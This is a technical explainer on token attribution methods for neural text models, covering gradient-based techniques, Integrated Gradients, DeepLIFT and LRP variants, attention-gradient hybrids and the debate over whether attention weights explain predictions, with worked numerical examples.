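# Gradient-based, vector-based and perturbation-based attribution for neural text models

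## What attribution scores are and how the three families differ

An attribution method scores each word in a text model's input by how much it contributed to a particular output. If a sentiment classifier labels a film review positive, for example, the method might give "wonderful" a score of 0.4 and "the" 0.01. Engineers use these scores to find out why a classifier makes mistakes, or show the scores to users as highlighted text. Some researchers also use the scores in training, so that they come to match the words people would have marked.

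There is no agreed way to compute attribution scores. Gradient-based methods take derivatives of the output, vector-based methods work with the vectors that the model passes from layer to layer, and perturbation-based methods change the text and run the model again. Understanding why these methods measure different things requires a rough picture of what happens inside the model.

### From tokens to a probability

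Almost every current text model is a transformer, a kind of neural network that processes all the positions of a text in parallel. It works on tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). BERT, a Google model that much of the attribution literature still uses, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018).

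The model first replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding. In the smaller version of BERT, this vector has 768 numbers and also encodes the token's position. At this stage, the vector for "film" contains no information about whether the review calls the film wonderful or dreadful.

That information arrives through attention. For each token i, a layer computes a weight aᵢⱼ for every token j that token i may draw on. It does so by multiplying the two tokens' vectors by learned matrices, taking the dot product of the results and rescaling, so that the weights for token i are positive and add up to 1. Then it forms the weighted sum

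Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼW

where xⱼ is the vector of token j as it enters the layer and W is another learned matrix. Several such operations, called heads, run side by side (12 of them in the smaller BERT). The layer adds their results to token i's old vector, which therefore keeps part of its earlier content. Finally a feed-forward network, two matrices with a non-linear function between them, transforms each token's vector separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the full equations, including a normalisation step that this outline skips.

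The smaller BERT has 12 of these layers. After the first, the vector at "film" already contains some information from "wonderful". Attribution is hard because, after the twelfth, every vector mixes information from the whole text, with no label showing which token each part came from.

The model multiplies its final vector by one more matrix to get logits, one unnormalised score for each possible answer. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2 for "positive" and −1 for "negative" give probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. If the first logit rises from 2 to 4, its probability only rises from about 0.95 to 0.99. Researchers can attribute either the logit or the probability, and the choice affects the scores, since a word that adds a lot to the logit may add very little to the probability.

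BERT is an encoder, so each token's vector can depend on the tokens to its left and right. Devlin and colleagues put a special classification token at the start of every text, and a classifier built on BERT passes that token's final vector through one added layer, which outputs a logit for each label. In decoders such as the GPT models, a token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it, which suits these models to generating text. A decoder outputs a logit for every token in the vocabulary that might come next. Attribution works on both kinds of model, but a decoder needs a new set of scores for each token it generates. These scores are also harder to interpret, because both grammar and meaning affect which token comes next. Ferrando and colleagues therefore describe contrastive versions of the methods, which explain why the model predicted one particular token rather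 than another.

### Faithful scores and plausible scores

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the usual definition, in which the explanation for an input of n tokens is a list of n real numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the estimated importance of token i to the model's prediction. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, restrict the scores to the range 0 to 1, while other methods produce signed scores, so a token can count against a label as well as for it.

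The definition doesn't guarantee that the estimate is good, and "good" could mean two different things. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the scores with a human rationale, the set of words that a person marked as the reason for the label. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses this practice.

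Plausibility and faithfulness can differ widely. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier (an older type than the transformer) to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the held-out test posts. Their attribution method, LIME, gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". No person would use these words to tell the two topics apart, so the explanation is implausible. But it is probably faithful, because classifiers pick up regularities like the one in the training data. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class. If another method had scored "God" and "scripture" highest for the same classifier, readers would have found the explanation plausible and accepted a classifier that depended on formatting.

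Jacovi and Goldberg think this second case may be the worst one. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. They also conclude from the distinction that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. This rules out using human rationales as the ground truth for faithfulness, even when a dataset includes them.

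One common test of faithfulness deletes the highest-scoring words and checks whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently, though they don't endorse this assumption. They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, and someone who looks hard enough will find an input where it goes wrong. They think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and type of input.

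### Training on the scores

Explanation regularisation uses human rationales for a different purpose. The idea is to train a text classifier so that its attribution scores match the words people marked, in the hope that it will then rely on those words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, write the objective as

total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

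The classification loss is the ordinary one, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The explanation loss is large when the attribution scores differ greatly from the human rationale. λ sets the balance between the two losses, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Each training example has a text, a label and a rationale, but the classifier doesn't need rationales once it is trained.

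If an annotator marks "truly" and "wonderful" in the text "a truly wonderful little film", the rationale is (0, 1, 1, 0, 0), or (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) when rescaled to sum to 1. If the attribution scores are (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3), the mean absolute error is 0.2. Training changes the model's parameters to reduce this error while keeping the label right. Other measures are also in use. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and applies it only to texts labelled "detrimental content". It tests nine values of λ between 0.001 and 10, so there is evidently no settled view of how much weight the explanation loss should have.

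The guided technique is the attribution method inside the explanation loss. Ferreira and colleagues require it to be differentiable and to use little time and memory. It has to be differentiable because training computes how the total loss would change with each parameter of the model, and that computation runs through the attribution scores. A hard cut-off or a sorting step in the scoring procedure would block it. Speed matters because their training set has 6,920 sentences and one of their configurations goes through it 25 times, which makes 173,000 sets of scores for a single training run. A method that takes a second per sentence is usable for inspecting a few predictions, but at that rate the scores alone would take two days.

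Most of this work concerns encoders. Joshi and colleagues assume a BERT-style classifier throughout, though *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) also covers the decoders Pythia and GPT-Neo. The main attraction is better performance on out-of-domain data, meaning test data from a different source than the training data. For example, a model that relies on "wonderful" should handle restaurant reviews better than one that relies on directors' names. But the explanation loss is computed only from the scores. If the guided technique is unfaithful, training can make the scores look human while the model goes on using other words, so the choice of attribution method affects what the model learns.

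### What each family needs

A gradient-based method scores tokens using the derivatives of the model's output with respect to the input. These derivatives measure how much the output would change if each number in a token's embedding changed slightly. Computing them requires a backward pass, which runs through the model in reverse, after the forward pass that produces the output. Because an embedding has hundreds of numbers, the method also needs a rule for combining their derivatives into one score per token.

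Vector-based methods score tokens from the attention weights and internal vectors that the model already computes in its forward pass. The simplest method uses the attention weights of one layer as the scores. More elaborate methods split each internal vector into parts, one for each input token, and track those parts through the layers. Ferrando and colleagues call this family "context mixing", while *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "vector-based". These methods depend on the transformer's design and don't carry over to models without attention.

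A perturbation-based method alters the input, or a token's internal vectors, and measures how the output changes. The simplest version deletes a word, runs the model again and uses the drop in probability as the word's score. If all the alterations are to the input, the method needs only the model's outputs, so Ribeiro and colleagues could apply LIME to random forests as easily as to neural networks. This is often the only family available for a proprietary model that users reach only through a company's interface, because the interface exposes neither gradients nor attention weights, as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out. Each alteration requires a forward pass, and the total compute becomes very large when the output is a long generated text.

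Researchers have used all three families to guide training, but some more than others. Perturbation methods need little access to the model, but that is no advantage to someone training it, who already has full access, and the many forward passes are a drawback. Joshi and colleagues left perturbation methods out of their comparison for that reason.

Methods also differ in how much of the model they cover. Single-layer techniques use one layer, while whole-model techniques trace influence from the input tokens through all the layers. Many papers call these "local" and "global", which can be confusing because a "local" explanation often means one that concerns a single prediction. The standard single-layer technique uses attention weights from the top layer. By layer 12, however, the vector at the position of "film" also contains information from "wonderful", "not" and all the other words,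 so a large weight on it doesn't necessarily mean that the word "film" mattered. Whole-model vector-based techniques address this by combining the layers. The distinction matters mainly within the vector-based family, because derivatives with respect to the input embeddings and the effects of deleting an input word already pass through every layer.

Some researchers divide the field differently. Joshi and colleagues use gradient-based, attention-based and "learned" extractors, which are separate models trained to produce the scores. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit for comparing methods, includes only gradient-based and perturbation-based ones. Sun lists five families, treating LIME and the methods derived from Shapley values (a way of sharing out a joint payoff, from game theory) as separate families. Both work by altering inputs, and Ferrando and colleagues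 classify them as perturbation-based.

Some methods would be hard to classify under any scheme. Several multiply attention weights by gradients. DeepLIFT, introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), goes backwards through the network like a gradient method but passes down finite differences instead of derivatives. Value Zeroing sets one token's vector to zero inside the attention step and measures how far the resulting vectors move. This alteration makes it perturbation-based by the definition above, even though it needs the same internal access as a vector-based method.

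### A classifier with two words

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate a basic difficulty with a network small enough to check by hand. In a version for text, the input has two words, say "wonderful" and "superb", with strengths x₁ and x₂. The output is

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

A strength of 1 means the word is fully present, and 0 means it is absent. Values in between don't correspond to any actual text, but they are needed to compute derivatives. The text to explain contains both words, so the input is (1, 1).

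Many methods also require a baseline, an "empty" input against which they measure contributions. Here it is (0, 0). For a real model, the user has to choose one, such as a row of zero vectors or a row of mask tokens (the placeholder that replaces hidden words in BERT's training), and different choices can give different scores.

The output is 0 with neither word and 1 with either "wonderful" or "superb" alone. With both it is still 1, because that is its maximum. Each word is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently fails, since what "superb" adds depends on whether "wonderful" is already there. Real classifiers behave similarly on a review full of praise, where the probability is already close to 1 and another compliment hardly changes it. Going from the baseline to the full text raises the output by 1, and the designer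 of an attribution method has to decide how to divide that 1 between the two words, or whether the scores need to add up to it at all.

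## Gradient-based methods

Each word in the two-word classifier has a single strength and therefore a single derivative, but a real model represents each token as an embedding of many numbers. If f is the logit to explain and xᵢ is the embedding of token i, the derivatives of f with respect to the numbers in xᵢ form a vector gᵢ of the same length, which is 768 in BERT-base. A single backward pass computes gᵢ for every token. Gradient-based methods differ mainly in how they turn gᵢ into a score or in how they alter the backward pass.

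### The plain gradient

The simplest method reduces gᵢ to one number and uses that as the score. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares three ways of doing so. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the derivatives, the L2 norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and the mean averages them, keeping their signs.

The choice of norm can change how words rank. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the gradient was (3, 3) for "wonderful" and (5, 0) for "film". "Wonderful" ranks first under the L1 norm (6 versus 5), but "film" ranks first under the L2 norm (5 versus about 4.2).

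The L2 norm of the gradient is the fastest rate at which the logit can rise when the embedding moves a short distance in any direction. The L1 norm is the fastest rate when each number in the embedding may change by the same small amount, up or down. The mean is harder to justify because it is proportional to the rate of change when all 768 numbers increase by the same amount, and there is no reason to think such a shift corresponds to any change of wording. Derivatives with opposite signs also cancel in the mean, so a token with gradient (3, −3) gets a mean of 0 even though the logit is sensitive to its embedding.

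Gradient norms are never negative, so "wonderful" and "dreadful" can both get high scores for the label "positive" if changing either word would strongly affect the logit. The plain gradient therefore measures sensitivity, and a user who wants to know which words counted for the label needs another method.

### Input×Gradient

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a linear model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next euro would earn more in the second investment. But if x₁ is 1,000 and x₂ is 50, the first investment contributes 1,050 and the second only 500.

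Input×Gradient makes the same correction for text by taking the dot product of the gradient and the embedding:

sᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ

Gradient × input scores a token by the dot product of its embedding and the gradient of the label's logit with respect to that embedding. The score estimates how much the logit would fall if the embedding shrank to the zero vector, assuming the logit keeps changing at its current rate. A positive score therefore means that the token counts for the label, and a negative score means that it counts against it. For example, a token with gradient (3, −4) and embedding (0.2, 0.5) scores 0.6 − 2.0 = −1.4, although the L2 norm of its gradient is 5.

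Such disagreements occur in practice. Bastings and colleagues ran a film review through a BERT sentiment classifier, and the token "eastwood" had the highest score under the L2 norm and the lowest under Input×Gradient. Both scores could be right, because the classifier could be sensitive to the name while the name counts against the label. But a developer who wants to know whether the classifier relies on actors' names could draw opposite conclusions from the two scores.

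### Saturation

Both methods fail on the two-word classifier, f = min(1, x₁ + x₂). At (1, 1) the sum is 2, so a small change in either strength leaves f at its maximum of 1, and both derivatives are 0. The plain gradient therefore gives "wonderful" and "superb" a score of 0, and Input×Gradient multiplies that 0 by 1, even though the two words raised the output to its maximum. This problem is called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2 but has a gradient of 0 at x = 2.

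If saturation shrank all the scores equally, it would do little harm, because the ranking would survive. The trouble is that parts of a network can saturate separately. Add a third word to the classifier, "film", with a small effect of its own:

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.1·x₃

With all three words present, Input×Gradient assigns 0 to both "wonderful" and "superb" and 0.1 to "film", so the least important word receives the highest score.

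SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added. It addresses the rapid fluctuation of gradients in deep networks but does little for saturation, because the noise would have to be large enough to push some copies below x₁ + x₂ = 1.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by collecting gradients along the way from the baseline input x′ to the actual input x, instead of only at the end. For each number xᵢ in the input, the score is

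IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the text. The integral is the average derivative along that line. To score a token, the user adds up the scores of the 768 numbers in its embedding.

On the two-word classifier with baseline (0, 0), the line consists of the points (α, α), where the output is min(1, 2α). The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 as long as 2α is below 1, and 0 after that. So

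IG₁ = (1 − 0) × (∫ from 0 to ½ of 1 dα + ∫ from ½ to 1 of 0 dα) = 0.5

and x₂ gets 0.5 by the same calculation. The two scores sum to 1, the difference in output between the text and the baseline. With "film" added, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, which is a sensible ranking.

Nobody can solve this integral exactly for a transformer, so in practice a sum over m points replaces it:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

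Each point requires a forward and a backward pass. With m = 5 on the two-word classifier, the points lie at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The derivative is 1 at two of them and 0 at the other three, so each word gets 0.4. With m = 25, each gets 0.48.

The choice of baseline can change the scores substantially. Suppose the baseline were (0.5, 0), so that "wonderful" was already half present. The sum of the strengths along the line is then 0.5 + 1.5α, which reaches 1 at α = ⅓. "Wonderful" gets 0.5 × ⅓ ≈ 0.17 and "superb" gets 1 × ⅓ ≈ 0.33. "Superb" now has twice the score of "wonderful", although the model and the text are the same as before.

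For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings. They acknowledge that no actual text has such embeddings, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector roughly represents a word with no importance. Other common baselines are the average embedding and the mask, padding or unknown-word token. The points between the baseline and the input are just as artificial, and the scores depend on how the model behaves there.

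The method has still produced useful findings. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a classifier that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. Most of the high-scoring words made sense, such as "how many" for numerical answers. But the classifier also treated "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, which suggests that it learned an accidental pattern in the training data.

### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

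Integrated Gradients deals with the flat region by running the model many times. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead keep a single backward pass and change how it is calculated.

An ordinary backward pass multiplies derivatives along every path from the output to the input and adds up the paths. At a linear step the derivative is just the weight. At a non-linear function φ, such as the widely used ReLU, φ(z) = max(0, z), it is the slope of φ at the current value z. Ancona and colleagues proved that, in networks built from linear steps and such functions, the basic versions of DeepLIFT and LRP amount to replacing this slope:

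| Method | Factor at each non-linear function | Final multiplication | Scores on the two-word classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | φ′(z) | input | 0 and 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (φ(z) − φ(z̄)) / (z − z̄) | input minus baseline | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LRP, ε-rule | φ(z) / z | input | 0 and 0 |

Here z̄ is the same unit's value on the baseline input. The last column comes from writing the classifier as a small ReLU network, with z = 1 − x₁ − x₂, h = max(0, z) and f = 1 − h. On the baseline, z̄ = 1 and h = 1. On the text, z = −1 and h = 0. The ReLU's slope at −1 is 0, so the ordinary gradient is also 0. DeepLIFT replaces this slope with (0 − 1) / (−1 − 1) = ½. Multiplying ½ by the weights on either side of the ReLU, both −1, and by the change in x₁, which is 1, gives 0.5.

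DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in attribution scores. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(0, x − 10). Input×Gradient gives x a score of 0 at x = 9.9 and 10.1 at x = 10.1, although the output rises only from 0 to 0.1. With a baseline of 0, DeepLIFT gives x a score of 0.1 at x = 10.1.

The factor for LRP is 0 / −1 = 0, so LRP has the same problem as the gradient here. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP's ε-rule gives the same scores as Input×Gradient in any network whose only non-linear functions are ReLUs, although Sundararajan and colleagues group LRP with DeepLIFT as methods that avoid the saturation problem.

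LRP's inventors had a different picture in mind, in which the output is a quantity of "relevance" that flows back through the network. Each unit j passes its relevance Rⱼ to the units i that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)) × Rⱼ

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a unit with the value 6 received 2 from one input and 4 from another, and its relevance is 3, then 1 goes to the first input and 2 to the second. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what goes to ε and to constants in the network. In the two-word classifier the constant 1 in f = 1 − h takes all of it, which is why the words get nothing.

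*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) tested many methods with altered backward passes on image classifiers and found that, of these, only DeepLIFT's explanations depended on the parameters of the later layers. The other explanations therefore can't reflect how the model chose between labels. But this result can't hold for every version of LRP, because the ε-rule is sometimes equivalent to Input×Gradient, which does depend on the later layers.

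### LRP for transformers

Attention doesn't fit the scheme in the table because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the text, the attention weights and the value vectors (the xⱼW that a layer sums). Ancona and colleagues show with a two-variable example that DeepLIFT's scores no longer sum to the correct total when a network multiplies its units together. LRP's proportional rule has no obvious extension to such products, and the softmax and the normalisation step cause further problems. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations for transformers applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the feed-forward networks.

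CP-LRP, a 2022 version of LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the value vectors. This is simple but omits any effect a word has by changing the attention weights. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) therefore derives rules for the operations that CP-LRP leaves out.

For a product of an attention weight and a value, each factor gets half the relevance. For the softmax, which turns scores xᵢ into weights sᵢ, the rule is

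Rᵢ = xᵢ × (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

where R′ is the relevance that arrives from above. If the scores are 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If relevance of 1 arrives at the first weight and none at the second, the first score gets 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second gets 0. The remaining 0.76 goes to an implicit constant. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss on the ground that a softmax produces equal, non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output isn't due to the input.

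Normalisation divides each vector by its own spread. Doubling every number in the vector also doubles the spread and leaves the result unchanged, so a rule based on the derivative at the current input would assign about 99% of the relevance to a constant and pass almost none back. AttnLRP, like CP-LRP before it, treats the spread as a fixed number and passes the relevance back unchanged.

All this still takes one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the result as the input multiplied by a gradient computed with modified rules, which makes its relation to Input×Gradient clear. The pass also gives a relevance score for every unit inside the model. Achtibat and colleagues used these scores to study the small language model Phi-1.5, which continued "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". They found a relevant neuron in layer 17 that responded to texts about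 cold. When they switched it off and amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store.

Under the half-and-half rule, the scores depend on the order of multiplication, even when the function is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the three numbers get scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6.

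You et al. also doubt that relevance should pass through the softmax. They argue that when attention is nearly uniform, the weights reflect default behaviour, and spreading relevance over them credits words that contributed nothing. AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP in Achtibat et al.'s deletion tests, but You et al. found that in BERT, CP-LRP agreed more closely with the effect of removing single words. Treating the weights as constants helped most in the middle and late layers, so the best rule may differ by layer.

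In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier versions of LRP ignore the encoding of token positions and so lose the relevance that belongs to it. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which aims to remove the need to adapt LRP to each new architecture. It runs on the graph of elementary operations that deep-learning software already records for computing derivatives.

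### Multiplying attention by gradients

Another group of methods takes derivatives with respect to the attention weights instead of the embeddings. Each derivative measures how much the logit would change if one token attended slightly more to another. Multiplying the derivative by the attention weight estimates how much that weight contributes to the logit. This is Input×Gradient applied to attention.

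Suppose the classification token gives "the" an attention weight of 0.6, "wonderful" 0.3 and "but" 0.1, and the corresponding derivatives are 0.1, 2 and −3. By attention alone, "the" would rank first. Multiplying each weight by its derivative gives 0.06, 0.6 and −0.3, so "wonderful" ranks first and "but" counts against the label.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, built a whole-model technique on this idea. For each layer b they compute

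Ā⁽ᵇ⁾ = I + meanₕ (∇A⁽ᵇ⁾ ⊙ R⁽ᵇ⁾)⁺

where ∇A holds the derivatives with respect to the attention weights, R holds the LRP relevance of those weights, ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry, the plus sign sets negative values to zero, and the mean runs over the heads. The identity matrix I accounts for the part of each token's vector that skips the attention step. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers traces influence back to the input, and the row for the classification token contains the scores. Because the derivatives belong to one particular label, different labels get different scores, which is not the case when the calculation uses attention weights alone.

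The same researchers then dropped LRP. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021) replaces R with the attention weights themselves and extends the method to models with separate encoders and decoders. Achtibat and colleagues object that discarding negative values hides evidence against the label, such as "but" in the example. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) tries keeping the complete gradient, or its absolute value. If the signs are kept, however, two negative entries from successive layers multiply to a positive one, which makes the final sign hard to interpret. These methods aren't specific to text. Chefer and colleagues tested their first version mainly on image models, with one text-classification problem, and *GRAF-VLA* (2026) adapts a recent descendant to models that turn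 images and instructions into actions.

Grad-ELLM is a hybrid for decoders. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, start from the attention output at the position that predicts the next token, o = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢ, where λᵢ is the attention weight on token i and vᵢ its value vector. They approximate the logit l of the next token as a linear function of o, whose coefficients are the derivatives w_c = ∂l/∂o_c for each number c in the vector. Substituting the sum for o splits the logit among the tokens, and the score of token i in that layer is

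Hᵢ = ReLU( Σ_c w_c · λᵢ · vᵢ_c )

For a single head, Σ_c w_c vᵢ_c is exactly the derivative of the logit with respect to λᵢ. Up to this point, the formula is the same product of attention and gradient that Chefer and colleagues' second method uses, but Grad-ELLM replaces the attention weights. Softmax weights tend to concentrate on a few tokens, so Huang and Chan take the raw similarities used to compute them and rescale these to run from 0 to 1. Similarities of 1, 4 and 5 would give softmax weights of about 0.01, 0.27 and 0.72, but rescaling gives 0, 0.75 and 1. More tokens therefore get a substantial score, though the scores no longer use the weights that the model applied.

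Grad-ELLM also adds up the scores of several layers instead of multiplying matrices. It therefore credits position i with everything in the vector at that position, including what earlier layers moved there from other words. Its derivation leaves out the feed-forward networks. Huang and Chan try 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers and keep the number that scores best on their own faithfulness measure for each model and dataset, so anyone using the method on a new task also has to choose the number of layers.

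None of these hybrids escapes saturation. Where the output is flat, the derivatives with respect to the attention weights are zero too.

### Choices the user has to make

The choice between explaining the logit and explaining the probability matters more for some methods than for others. In a binary classifier with a single logit f, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p)·gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of f with respect to token i's embedding. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every token, so the plain gradient and Input×Gradient each rank the tokens the same way under either choice. Under Integrated Gradients, the factor varies along the path. It is 0.25 where p is 0.5 and about 0.01 where p is 0.99, so the scores for the probability mostly reflect the part of the path where the classifier is undecided. This fits with Bastings and colleagues' finding that the choice made a real difference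 only for Integrated Gradients. When each label has its own logit, the probability also depends on the competing labels, so a word that raises all the logits equally contributes to the logit but not to the probability.

The L2 norm is useful for finding any word that affects the model's output, while the dot product is useful for finding which words count for and against a label.

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They sometimes average the scores over several baselines, which they make for DNA by shuffling the original sequence. Running the model on the baseline alone also helps in interpreting the scores. If a sentiment classifier already favours "positive" on an empty input, the scores explain only the rest of the prediction.

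Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores within 5% of the difference in output, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was so non-linear. Huang and Chan used 16 for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, partly to save memory. Comparing the sum of the scores with the difference in output shows whether more steps are needed. On the two-word classifier, 5 steps give a sum of 0.8 instead of 1, and 25 steps give 0.96. This check can miss errors, because a score that is too high for one token can cancel out a score that is too low for another.

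## Vector-based methods

Vector-based methods use only the attention weights and internal vectors from the forward pass, so unlike methods that multiply attention weights by gradients, they don't need a backward pass.

The simplest method scores each token by the attention weight that the classification token gives it in the top layer, averaged over the heads. If the layer has two heads, and they give "wonderful" weights of 0.5 and 0.1, its score is 0.3. The scores take almost no computation. They are never negative, sum to 1, and are the same for every label.

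### The dispute over attention weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain predictions in text classification, question answering and sentence inference. They mainly used recurrent networks, which predate transformers. These networks read the text word by word, once in each direction, and update a running state at each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

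"Attention is not Explanation" first compared attention weights with gradients and with the change in output when each word is left out. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, attention had an average τ of about 0.44 with gradients and 0.34 with the leave-one-out scores. On newsgroup posts about baseball, the averages were 0.07 and 0.06. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed better with each other than with attention.

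When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a model that processes each word separately, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.67 on film reviews. This suggests that attention weights are harder to interpret when the vectors they apply to already mix information from several words, as in the extreme case of a transformer's top layer.

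Next, they shuffled the attention weights for each text 100 times, without changing the hidden states, and took the median change in output. The change was often small, even when one word originally had most of the attention.

Jain and Wallace also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01. In a negative review that complained of "a waste of time", the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. Notes on hospital patients with diabetes were an exception, since changing the weights did change the predictions. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in these notes reliably indicate diabetes.

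Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiments with altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace detached the weights and chose new ones for each text, so they never showed that any model would attend to "was". The average film review in their data has 179 tokens, and with that many weights to adjust, it is easy to find different sets that produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

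They then checked whether the models depended on attention. With equal weights for all words, the F1 score (an accuracy measure that combines precision and recall) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the newsgroup posts. Shuffling the weights will change little when a model hardly depends on them, so the newsgroup posts are a poor test of attention.

Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the model with eight random seeds. The attention weights were similar across seeds for sentences from film reviews, but for notes about patients without diabetes they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less unusual.

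Another experiment used a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave it fixed attention weights from other models and measured its F1 score:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
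| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial recurrent model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

They trained the adversarial model in the last row to match the original model's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible. On full film reviews, one such model reached an F1 score of 0.906 with clearly different weights, though the weights could not differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's search. But adversarial weights usually did little to help the simple network.

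The original weights therefore pick out words that are informative about the label. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the simple network is a different model and might benefit from words that the recurrent model hardly used. The adversarial models don't prove that the original weights are unfaithful either. They have different parameters and may reach the same predictions in a different way, in which case each model's weights could be faithful to its own computation. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants plausible or faithful explanations, and that researchers looking for a single faithful explanation should be cautious.

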